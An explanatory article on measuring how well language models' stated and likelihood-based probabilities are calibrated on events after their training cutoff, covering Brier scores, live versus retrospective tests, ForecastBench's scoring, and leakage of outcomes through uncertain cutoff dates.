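# Calibration of language model probabilities on events after the training cutoff

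## What it means for a model to be calibrated about the future

A large language model learns from text that ends at some date, its *training cutoff*. In principle the text contains nothing about later events, although the cutoff date a developer publishes is only approximate. When someone asks the model how likely a later event is, its answer is a forecast that anyone can check once the outcome is known. The model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability occur. Researchers have put forecasting questions to language models since about 2021. Many now take the questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, because these markets define in advance what counts as a yes.

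### One forecast, from question to score

On 18 June 2025 Real Madrid played the Saudi club Al Hilal in football's Club World Cup. Before the match, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, asked several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, for the probability of each result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's documentation gives GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023, some twenty months before the match. GPT-4o received the market prices, which put Madrid's chance of winning at about 74%, and summaries of ten news items, which covered an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer and a fever that might keep Kylian Mbappé out of the Madrid side. It answered 70% for Madrid, 20% for a draw and 10% for Al Hilal, and explained that Madrid's line-up problems and new coach made a draw slightly more likely. Given the same material,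 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 79% for Madrid, 13% for a draw and 8% for Al Hilal.

The match ended 1–1. A question's *resolution* is its settlement as yes, no or a value, under criteria fixed in advance. This match had three yes-or-no questions, one per result, and only the draw resolved yes. The usual measure for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. For GPT-4o the three squared differences are 0.70² = 0.49, (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 and 0.10² = 0.01, which average 0.38. Gemini's forecast scores 0.46. Giving each result a probability of one third, which requires no knowledge of football, would have scored 0.22.

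Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one team's failure to win doesn't show that 70% was the wrong probability. Teams with a 70% chance of winning fail to win three times in ten, and this may have been one of those times.

Two periods separate GPT-4o's training cutoff from the end of the football match. They meet at the *forecast date*, and the model must make its prediction using only information from before that date. The *information gap* runs from the training cutoff to the forecast date. It was twenty months in this case, and the ten news summaries covered part of it. The *forecast horizon* runs from the forecast date to the event or deadline, and nothing the model is allowed to read can cover it. The horizon was short for the football match but is much longer for a question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues,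 2026). That question is whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026, with a forecast date of 3 December 2025. The criteria require a written agreement signed by authorised representatives of both governments, and they exclude informal understandings and unilateral pauses.

The football forecast came from a *live test*, in which the questions are still open when the model answers. The ceasefire question came from a *retrospective test*, in which the outcome was already settled when the researchers ran the model, so they had to withhold everything published after the forecast date. *Leakage* is any route by which later information still reaches the forecast. One precaution is a *frozen archive*, a fixed, time-stamped collection of documents that the model searches instead of the live web.

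### Two kinds of model, two kinds of probability

GPT-4o is a *tuned model*. Its developer started with a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and trained it further on instructions, human preferences or reinforcement-learning rewards. This further training can change how well the model's probabilities match real outcomes. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. For example, Turtel and colleagues call GPT-OSS-120B the "base model" before their own forecasting training, although OpenAI had already tuned it to follow instructions.

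The 70% for Madrid is a *stated probability*, a number the model wrote as its answer. There is another way to get one. At each point in a text a language model assigns a chance to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the chance of a whole phrase *w*₁ … *w*ₙ after a context *c* is the product of the successive token chances, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets out:

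P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

A researcher computes a *likelihood-based probability* from the chances a model assigns to possible next tokens. For example, a model given the context "Real Madrid's match against Al Hilal ended in a" might assign "win" a chance of 0.42, "draw" 0.12 and "defeat" 0.06, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other words. Dividing each of the three chances by their sum, 0.60, gives probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The token chances in this example are invented to match the probabilities GPT-4o wrote. In a real model, the likelihood-based and written probabilities need not match.

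### Ten questions and three forecasters

Suppose a model forecasts ten events. It gives five of them a 20% probability, and one of those five happens. It gives the other five a 60% probability, and three of those happen. A *reliability curve* plots observed frequency against forecast probability. This model's curve has two points, at (20%, 20%) and (60%, 60%). Both lie on the diagonal, where frequency equals probability, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these ten forecasts. Its Brier score is the average of the squared errors. The first group has four squared errors of 0.04 and one of 0.64, which add up to 0.80. The second has three of 0.16 and two of 0.36, which add up to 1.20. The total of 2.00 divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.20.

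Now add two rivals who answer the same questions.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 20% on five, 60% on five | 20% and 60% | 0.20 |
| Base rate only | 40% on all ten | 40% | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 5% on five, 95% on five | 20% and 60% | 0.27 |

Four of the ten events happened, so the base rate is 40%, and the second forecaster gives that number every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated as well. The single point on the curve sits on the diagonal, yet the forecasts never distinguish one question from another, and nobody could use them to tell which events to prepare for. The overconfident forecaster sorts the questions into exactly the same two groups as the model and still ends up with a worse score than the one who cannot sort them at all. (Five questions per group are of course far too few for a real test, since chance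 alone could move any of these points a long way.)

Paleka and colleagues give a clearer example. A conclave has 100 cardinals, and forecasters answer "Will Cardinal X become Pope?" for each one. A forecaster who always answers 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won and none of the others did. Yet the second forecast is more useful and has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. A good calibration result therefore means little unless we know how a constant forecast would have done on the same questions.

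On real questions, the margin over that constant forecast can be small. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and no news. On the later questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, while the base rate would have scored 0.216. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the base rate.

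The Brier score has a property that makes it hard to game. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*. The share of correct guesses is not strictly proper. Yang and colleagues compare two forecasters of an event whose true probability is 60%, one who says 60% and one who says 100%. Both predict yes and are right equally often, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

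### Why the events have to come after the cutoff

Olivia Rodrigo's song "Vampire" reached number one on the Billboard Hot 100 in July 2023. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training text extends past that date, to recall which song had topped the chart. It gave "Vampire" 100% and added the song's first-week streaming figures, which earns a perfect Brier score of 0. With enough questions of this kind, a model could produce a flawless reliability curve without forecasting anything, and the curve would measure only memory. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its forecaster only on events that resolved after the model's cutoff, because its parameters cannot contain their outcomes.

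Memory can also worsen a model's score. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models released in 2026 about 1,300 Polymarket questions that had resolved between the start of 2023 and the start of 2025, and told them to use whatever they remembered. When a model remembered the right outcome, it was confident and its Brier score was close to zero, but when it remembered a wrong one, the score was an order of magnitude worse. In the recall test by Yang and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. A reliability curve for old events therefore mixes true memories, false memories and reasoning in unknown proportions.

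This may be why scores do not collapse at the cutoff. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus was, if anything, somewhat better calibrated on the later questions but somewhat worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, though the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. They also found that, for all four Claude models, heavily traded questions were no harder than obscure ones in the earlier period but were harder in the later one. Memory of widely reported events would produce this pattern but can hardly be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B showed it too, and Li and colleagues place both periods after that model's cutoff.

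Their study also shows how easily a test of events after the cutoff can include events from before it. They count every question that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as post-cutoff for all the Claude models. But they list January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 480 of the roughly 1,150 "post-cutoff" questions for that model had resolved by then.

### What people want the probabilities for

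The most obvious reason to measure calibration is that people act on the probabilities a model gives. Suppose a firm can pay $20,000 to insure against a loss of $100,000. On average, the insurance saves money when the chance of the loss is above 20%. If a model says 10%, but events to which it gives 10% happen 30% of the time, the firm declines the insurance and is $10,000 worse off on average. Yang and colleagues argue that for people who care about risk, a well-calibrated forecast can lead to better decisions than one with a better Brier score. Miscalibration is more dangerous when the answer looks precise. Li and colleagues warn that users tend to trust calibrated-looking numbers more than their reliability warrants, especially in finance and policy.

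A more ambitious use comes from AI safety research. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using very capable language models purely as predictors. A user gives the model an observation, such as a researcher starting a project, and the model predicts what an observer would see a year later. These predictions are only as good as the model's conditional probabilities, meaning the probability it assigns to one observation given another. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that current models predict the future when prompted this way. Their best guess is that the models mostly produce text that someone might write today under a future date.

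The training of base models gives some reason to expect them to be calibrated. It minimises *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log loss is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so a model that minimises it well should be roughly calibrated on text like its training text. But the world changes after the cutoff, so the frequencies the model learned may no longer hold in text about later events. Also, a good probability for the next word is not necessarily a good probability for an event.

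## Choosing between a live test and a retrospective one

Base models' training gives some reason to expect them to be calibrated, but only a test on real events can show whether they are calibrated on events after the cutoff. The tester first has to choose the events. Researchers use three designs.

In a live test, researchers record the model's forecasts on open questions before a deadline and wait for the outcomes. In a *post-cutoff retrospective test*, they take questions that were settled after the training cutoff, choose a forecast date between the cutoff and the outcome, block the model's access to later documents and score the answers immediately. In a *pre-cutoff retrospective test*, the events happened before the cutoff, and the prompt tells the model to ignore anything it knows from after the forecast date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) reports that researchers who use language models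 for macroeconomic forecasting often use such prompts. A year of quarterly growth figures contains only four observations, so these researchers have few post-cutoff outcomes to test on.

| Design | What the tester does | Wait for scores | Main cost | Leakage it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | Collects open questions, records forecasts by a deadline, scores them as events settle | Days to years, depending on the horizon | Time, and a new round for every new model | None about the outcome, though a model can copy a market price |
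| Post-cutoff retrospective test | Picks questions settled after the cutoff, sets a forecast date, blocks later documents | None | Finding enough questions and building a dated archive | Training data from after the stated cutoff, misdated documents, biased choice of questions |
| Pre-cutoff retrospective test | Picks older settled questions, tells the model to ignore later knowledge | None | Little beyond running the model | Memory of the outcome, plus every route open to a post-cutoff test |

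Monetary costs are harder to compare. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

The pre-cutoff test is the easiest design to run but the weakest, because models do not reliably ignore what they know when told to (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026). It can still measure memory. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, divides its questions into three periods according to the model's cutoff. Comparing scores on older and newer settled questions shows whether the model has an advantage on past events, and comparing settled questions with live ones shows whether a retrospective score predicts a live one. According to *FinForesight*, it is still unclear whether retrospective scores predict live ones in finance, even when the tester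 controls what the model can read.

The choice of test can affect whether a system appears to beat human forecasters. In one early result, a forecasting system scored 0.0934 on 177 settled questions from Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts, where the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports that an informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result. The review finds leakage plausible, through confusion about the model's cutoff and faulty dates in Google's search results. A handful of leaked answers could produce a lead of only 0.0018. The review also points out that the lead depended on rescaling the system's probabilities but not the crowd's. Without the rescaling, the system scored 0.0999.

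### The shrinking supply of settled questions

A post-cutoff test has a limited window. If *C* is the training cutoff, *F* the forecast date, *R* the resolution date and *N* today, the test needs *C* ≤ *F* < *R* ≤ *N*. It follows that

(*F* − *C*) + (*R* − *F*) ≤ *N* − *C*

In a retrospective test, the information gap plus the forecast horizon cannot exceed the time since the cutoff. For a model with a cutoff at the end of January 2026, a tester working in early December 2026 has about ten months to divide between the two. Nobody can run a clean retrospective test of that model's two-year forecasts before 2028.

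The window for retrospective tests is also getting narrower. Paleka and colleagues show that developers' stated cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, while faster development leaves less time between a model's release and its replacement. If developers start updating their models' knowledge continuously, retrospective tests may become impossible. Old question sets don't help. As Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast*, questions about the future for last year's models are covered by the training data of this year's models.

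Comparing several models makes the shortage worse. A fair comparison gives every model the same questions, and only questions that resolved after the latest cutoff have answers outside every model's training data. Adding one recently trained model therefore removes every question that resolved before its cutoff, even for models with much earlier cutoffs. A stricter test would use only questions that resolved after the newest model's release date, which Paleka and colleagues recommend as the only firm limit on how recent its training data can be.

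Filtering reduces the number of questions further. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) took Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, discarded those about stock prices, those about other forecasts and those with little activity, and kept 449. That is enough for a rough comparison of average scores, but not for a detailed reliability curve. If the forecasts fell evenly into ten groups, each group would hold about 45 questions, and the standard error of a frequency near 50% would be √(0.25/45), or about 7.5 percentage points. A looser filter would keep more questions, but many of them would be junk, such as those on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, where people ask whether they will lift weights today. However, Paleka and colleagues found that the usual filter, a minimum number of forecasters, also removes many reasonable questions, especially those that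 resolve quickly.

### How ForecastBench runs a live test

A live test can always add new questions. The main example is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it so that no outcome exists yet when the models answer.

A new round starts every two weeks. Rounds originally contained 1,000 questions, half of them pairs for which models had to forecast every combination of outcomes. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a relaunch in October 2025 that reduced each round to 500 questions. Half are *market questions* from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates using five sources: the conflict database ACLED, the economic databases DBnomics and FRED, Wikipedia, and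 Yahoo Finance. One question from September 2025 was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley world record a month later. A market question takes a single forecast, while a dataset question can take up to eight, with deadlines between seven days and ten years away.

The system draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due but publishes them only on the due date, at midnight UTC. Teams then have 24 hours to submit forecasts, a window Karger and colleagues chose to limit opportunities for gaming. A model enters a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. It enters the main "tournament" leaderboard after 50 days, because the organisers found that they need about that much data for a reliable estimate. Many questions take far longer to resolve. In July 2024, a group of superforecasters,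 people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, answered 90 market questions. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, that 57 of them had resolved by August 2026.

The original rules gave market questions a provisional score while they were still open. Each night, the system compared the model's forecast with the previous day's crowd forecast on the source platform and used the squared difference as the score. If the model said 70% and the crowd had said 60%, the provisional score would be 0.01. If the event then happened, the final score would be 0.09. The provisional score measures agreement with the crowd, so it does not directly measure calibration, and Paleka and colleagues note that a model could get a near-perfect one by looking up the crowd forecast. The current market score seems to use only resolved questions. Dominus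 calculated a score of 75.58 from the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions, which matches the 75.6 shown on the leaderboard.

#### Comparing models that answered different questions

A model released in 2026 can't answer a live question from 2024. Since the relaunch, ForecastBench has therefore adjusted each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

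adjusted score = Brier score − γ + γ̄

Here γ is the question's difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty. For a market question on the tournament leaderboard, γ is the squared error of the market price. In an example where the average difficulty is 0.08 and two events both happen, Model A gives 80% to an event that the market put at 90%, and Model B gives 55% to an event that the market put at 50%. Model A has the better raw score, 0.04 against 0.20, but the adjusted scores are 0.11 for Model A and 0.03 for Model B, because only Model B's forecast was more accurate than the market's. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates one term for each question and one for each forecaster from everybody's scores. A question that most forecasters got badly wrong therefore counts as hard.

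The adjustment allows a comparison, but one that becomes less certain as the question sets overlap less. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts still date from July 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from them grows less reliable over time.

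In March 2026 ForecastBench also changed its headline number to the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. They first described the index as strictly proper but withdrew that claim in a correction dated 5 March. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published figure on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted error relative to the market had not changed. The figure fell because the average difficulty γ̄, which enters everyone's score, had risen by more than a third as new questions resolved. Figures from different dates are therefore not comparable. For autumn 2026 the institute announced a new superforecaster round, updated dataset questions, and questions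 that ask for quantiles of a quantity instead of a yes-or-no probability.

For a study of calibration, the market prices matter more than any of this, because tournament models may see the price as it stood when the system drew the questions. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, so a reliability curve for those forecasts would mostly describe the market. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own runs and found a typical Brier Index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price itself would have earned about 70.9. The runs without prices are better for studying a model's own probabilities, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the "baseline" leaderboard, which ranks those runs.

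### Why one test period is not enough

In September 2024, a forecaster might have faced the question "Will the US government resume collecting student loan payments in 2025?" The answers to this and many other questions about 2025 depended partly on who won the presidential election in November. A war or a pandemic can link questions in the same way, so the results of a test with hundreds of such questions may depend on only a few independent events.

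Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if tails, a one-third chance. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should say 50% each time. Over many repetitions of the game, that forecaster is perfectly calibrated. In any single game, however, about 67% or 33% of the flips come up heads, so the forecaster looks miscalibrated by 17 points. Someone who always says two-thirds will look perfectly calibrated in half of all games.

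Adding flips to the same game does not help. With *M* flips spread evenly over *K* separate games, the standard deviation of the observed frequency of heads is

√(1/(36*K*) + 2/(9*M*))

This comes to 16.7 percentage points for 1,000 flips in one game and 5.5 points for 1,000 flips spread over ten games. It would be 1.6 points if all 1,000 were independent fair flips.

The 2026 US Senate elections are a possible example of outcomes that share a cause. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) lists Polymarket's prices on the eve of the vote. They gave the Democratic candidate a 43% chance in Iowa, 53% in Kansas, 74% in Ohio and 75% in Michigan, and all four won. (Good Judgment sells superforecasts and has an interest in the comparison, but this example uses only the Polymarket prices.) These are four observations on a reliability curve, but they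 are closer to one independent observation if a national swing towards the Democrats lay behind all four wins.

Correlated questions also distort rankings. When many models compete on questions that depend on a 50-50 election, one that treats the result as certain has a good chance of finishing first, ahead of a model that averages over both results. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top scorer probably owes part of its rank to overconfidence that happened to match the result.

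Their remedy is to test on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates is not enough. Questions that resolve in January 2025 and questions that resolve in June 2025 both depend on the presidential election if both sets are forecast in September 2024. Moving the forecast date of the June questions to January removes this shared uncertainty, because the election result is known by then.

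Metaculus' live tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters show how much a single period can mislead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the AI team's score relative to the professionals for six seasons, where zero is a tie. The scores were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7, −20.0, −1.3 and −0.3. Someone who saw only the second and fourth seasons (the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025) would have concluded that AI forecasting was getting much worse. The competitors and questions also changed between seasons, so chance does not explain all the movement.

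It is hard to fit several periods into a recent model's ten-month window, which is a strong practical argument for live testing. But ForecastBench's 26 rounds a year are not 26 independent periods, because forecasts made two weeks apart about the same December deadline share almost all their uncertainty. Rounds are much closer to independent when they are several months apart and each round's deadlines fall before the next round begins.

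### Which design to use

For a quick comparison between two prompts or two models, a good test uses settled questions from after the latest training cutoff and gives every model the same documents from a frozen archive. The absolute scores deserve less weight than the difference between models on shared questions, because some flaws, such as questions that are too easy, affect all models and partly cancel out. They may not cancel if one model uses a shortcut that another misses. A developer who can wait two weeks can instead run a live test on Metaculus' *MiniBench*, a series of automated tournaments with somewhat poorer questions but faster results.

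A claim about how a system will perform in deployment needs a live test of the complete system, including its search tools, over several well-spaced periods and at the forecast horizons its users care about. A retrospective score is a poor substitute because, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, replaying the past usually means cutting the system off from the live web it would use in practice. During development, a short live run alongside a large retrospective test is a reasonable compromise. *OracleProto* (2026) describes one example, the evaluation of AIA Forecaster, which added a week of live forecasts. One week can expose gross leakage, but it covers only one of the several periods needed to support a claim about deployment.

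To measure calibration at long horizons, a tester has to choose between testing a current model and getting results soon. With a current model, the only clean method is to record live forecasts now, preferably for several deadlines on the same question as ForecastBench does, and to publish results as each deadline passes. The tester needs to wait until every question due at a deadline has resolved, because those that settle early are not a fair sample. The ten-year forecasts from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, for example, come due in 2034. A retrospective test of a model whose cutoff is several years old can measure multi-year calibration today, though newer models may behave differently.

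## Finding out what the model already knows

A retrospective test on post-cutoff events is only as reliable as the cutoff date it uses. Developers publish that date to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the preference data used for later tuning can contain newer facts. Some developers, including Mistral, don't publish a cutoff.

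A model can also receive newer information after training. Developers can supply it in a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A developer might also update a model without documenting the change. Most developers leave a version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged after release, but outsiders can verify this only for models whose weights anyone can download.

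Paleka and colleagues found a possible case of hidden knowledge in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. They asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the model answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt that gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two presidents had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The meeting was not announced until 8 November. However, in October the press had already discussed a possible November visit, so Paleka and colleagues caution that the model may have guessed the date.

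Researchers disagree about the published cutoff dates. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, lists August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Li and colleagues list January 2026. For GPT-5.4, Douven lists September 2024, while Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, list August 2025. One possible reason is that a model's reliable knowledge can end well before its training data does. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from models' answers about dated events, found that GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge fell off after September 2023, although OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024. The model itself gave its cutoff as September 2021. For base models, cutoffs can also be estimated from the verb tense they predict in sentences about dated events. The latest plausible date is the safe choice for a forecasting test, because a model with patchy knowledge of early 2024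 may still have learned how some questions from those months ended.

### How long to wait after the cutoff

A model's release date is a strict upper limit on how recent its knowledge can be only if nobody changes the weights or the system prompt afterwards. Starting from the release date also leaves fewer questions, so researchers usually compromise on a buffer of some months after the stated cutoff. Li and colleagues left out questions that resolved in the first half of 2025, a buffer of six months. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, required at least 31 days between a model's cutoff and the forecast date. When a developer gave only the month of the cutoff, they counted from the last day of that month.

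A 31-day buffer would have excluded the Biden–Xi meeting from a test of GPT-4o. It would be too short if a tester took August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but the training data ran to January 2026. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot prove that a model was never trained on the outcomes.

How well the buffer works also depends on which date it runs to. Zhang and Stadie require 30 days between the cutoff and a question's *resolution*. That keeps the outcome out of the training text, but the question may have opened months before the cutoff. If the forecast date is also before the cutoff, the training text may include news from between that date and the cutoff that nearly settled the question. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore excludes any question whose estimated start precedes the model's cutoff.

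### What a partial memory does to the results

Leakage does not require a model to remember an outcome perfectly. Zhang and Stadie describe the effect with a simple formula. If *h* is the forecast the model would make honestly and *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), the leaked forecast is

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

where *w* runs from 0 (no memory) to 1 (perfect memory). The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*, so the squared error shrinks by a factor of (1 − *w*)². A model with *w* = 0.5 gets 75% of the benefit of perfect memory.

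Suppose a model would honestly give 30% to each of ten events, and three of them happen. It would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. With *w* = 0.5, it gives 65% to the three events that happen and 15% to the seven that don't. The Brier score falls to 0.0525, but the reliability curve gets worse. The model looks underconfident because all the events at 65% happened and none of those at 15% did. If the model is really overconfident, the two distortions could partly cancel and produce a curve close to the diagonal.

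To measure the effect of exposure to outcomes, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Questions with no such documents showed no improvement. With the largest number of documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the model had the most to learn from the answer. The experiment used one model and brief additional training, so the exact amounts may not carry over to ordinary pretraining.

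### Telling a model to forget

A pre-cutoff test relies on telling the model to ignore later knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tests whether such instructions work, using nine models and about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments held between 2023 and 2025. About 200 questions had resolved before the earliest cutoff of any model, and about 275 resolved after the latest. Every model's training data could therefore include the answers to the first group but not the second.

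The experiment used four prompts. Each asked for a probability either directly or after step-by-step reasoning, and either set no date restriction or told the model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Each model answered each question three times per prompt, and the researchers averaged the answers. If the restriction worked, a model should have scored about equally well on both groups of questions.

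All nine models still did better on the older questions. When the models answered directly, the instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions, leaving a difference of 0.010, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving a difference of 0.111.

Asking the models to reason did not solve the problem. Without the date restriction, it made scores worse on old questions and better on new ones, perhaps because it interrupted direct recall. With the restriction, it changed little. The researchers had GPT-4o check the written reasoning for references to events after the permitted date, and human checkers agreed with 94% of its judgements in a sample of 36. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.097 compared with 0.067), even though their reasoning was slightly freer of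 such references (98.8% compared with 98.2%).

A model's reasoning does not always reveal whether it used knowledge of the outcome. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a Gemini model answered 4%, citing the rarity of ceasefires within a year. There was no ceasefire. The argument uses nothing from after the permitted date and would be sensible from a forecaster who didn't know the outcome, so nobody can tell from the text whether memory influenced the number. The evidence for leakage comes from the scores over many questions. In other cases, the leakage is obvious from the reasoning. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications.

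*Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives two pieces of evidence that the newer questions were not simply harder. The first is a natural experiment with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on them and DeepSeek 0.136, where lower is better. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek 0.23, so DeepSeek's lead on the late-2024 questions was probably not due to greater skill. The second is a human control. Metaculus forecasters, judged on their predictions from each question's first two weeks, scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24.

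Better prompts may help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that such instructions have both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results with recall-based prompts, especially where the forbidden knowledge was only causally related to the question. Those experiments measured whether answers stayed within the knowledge available at a given date, but not whether forecasting scores matched those of a model that had never seen the outcome. Models trained only on text from before a fixed date make the instruction unnecessary.

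### Why another study found almost no gap

Li and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result with their 3,000 Polymarket questions. Their prompts didn't tell the models to forget anything, so the models could use whatever they remembered. Still, every Claude model's Brier scores before and after the cutoff differed by about 0.03 or less, and the scores after the cutoff were better.

| Forecaster | Questions | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
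|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*) | Metaculus | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Human forecasters (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*) | Metaculus | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Li and colleagues) | Polymarket | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Li and colleagues) | Polymarket | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Li and colleagues) | Polymarket | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Li and colleagues) | Polymarket | 0.211 | 0.192 |

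Part of the improvement after the cutoff comes from the questions. Outcomes in the older period were closer to an even split between yes and no, which makes a constant forecast score worse. The Opus models beat that constant forecast by 0.026 before the cutoff and by 0.022 after it. This adjustment removes the apparent improvement, but it also shows no large effect of memory.

The mix of topics may explain why the studies disagree. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* balanced its questions across six fields, including politics and geopolitics, where leakage was worst. In the later Polymarket sample, only 98 of 1,502 questions were about politics or geopolitics, while 536 were about sports, cryptocurrency or weather and 745 were labelled "other".

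But topic alone probably cannot explain the difference. The gap of 0.010 for business questions remained after an instruction to forget, and Li and colleagues gave no such instruction. If the instruction removed 91% of the business gap, the original gap was about 0.11, and the same calculation gives about 0.17 for politics and geopolitics. Without the instruction, even the field with the least leakage had a gap several times larger than any in the Polymarket data.

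A better candidate explanation is how well known the individual events were, since the cutoff seems to matter mainly for prominent ones. Metaculus tournament questions tend to concern events that people discuss, whereas some markets concern events that little is written about, such as one day's temperature or a minor match. The Claude models' results also support this explanation, because after the cutoff their forecasts got worse on heavily traded questions relative to lightly traded ones. The shift was largest for Sonnet 4.5, whose Brier score on heavily traded questions was 0.026 better than on lightly traded ones before the cutoff and 0.019 worse after it.

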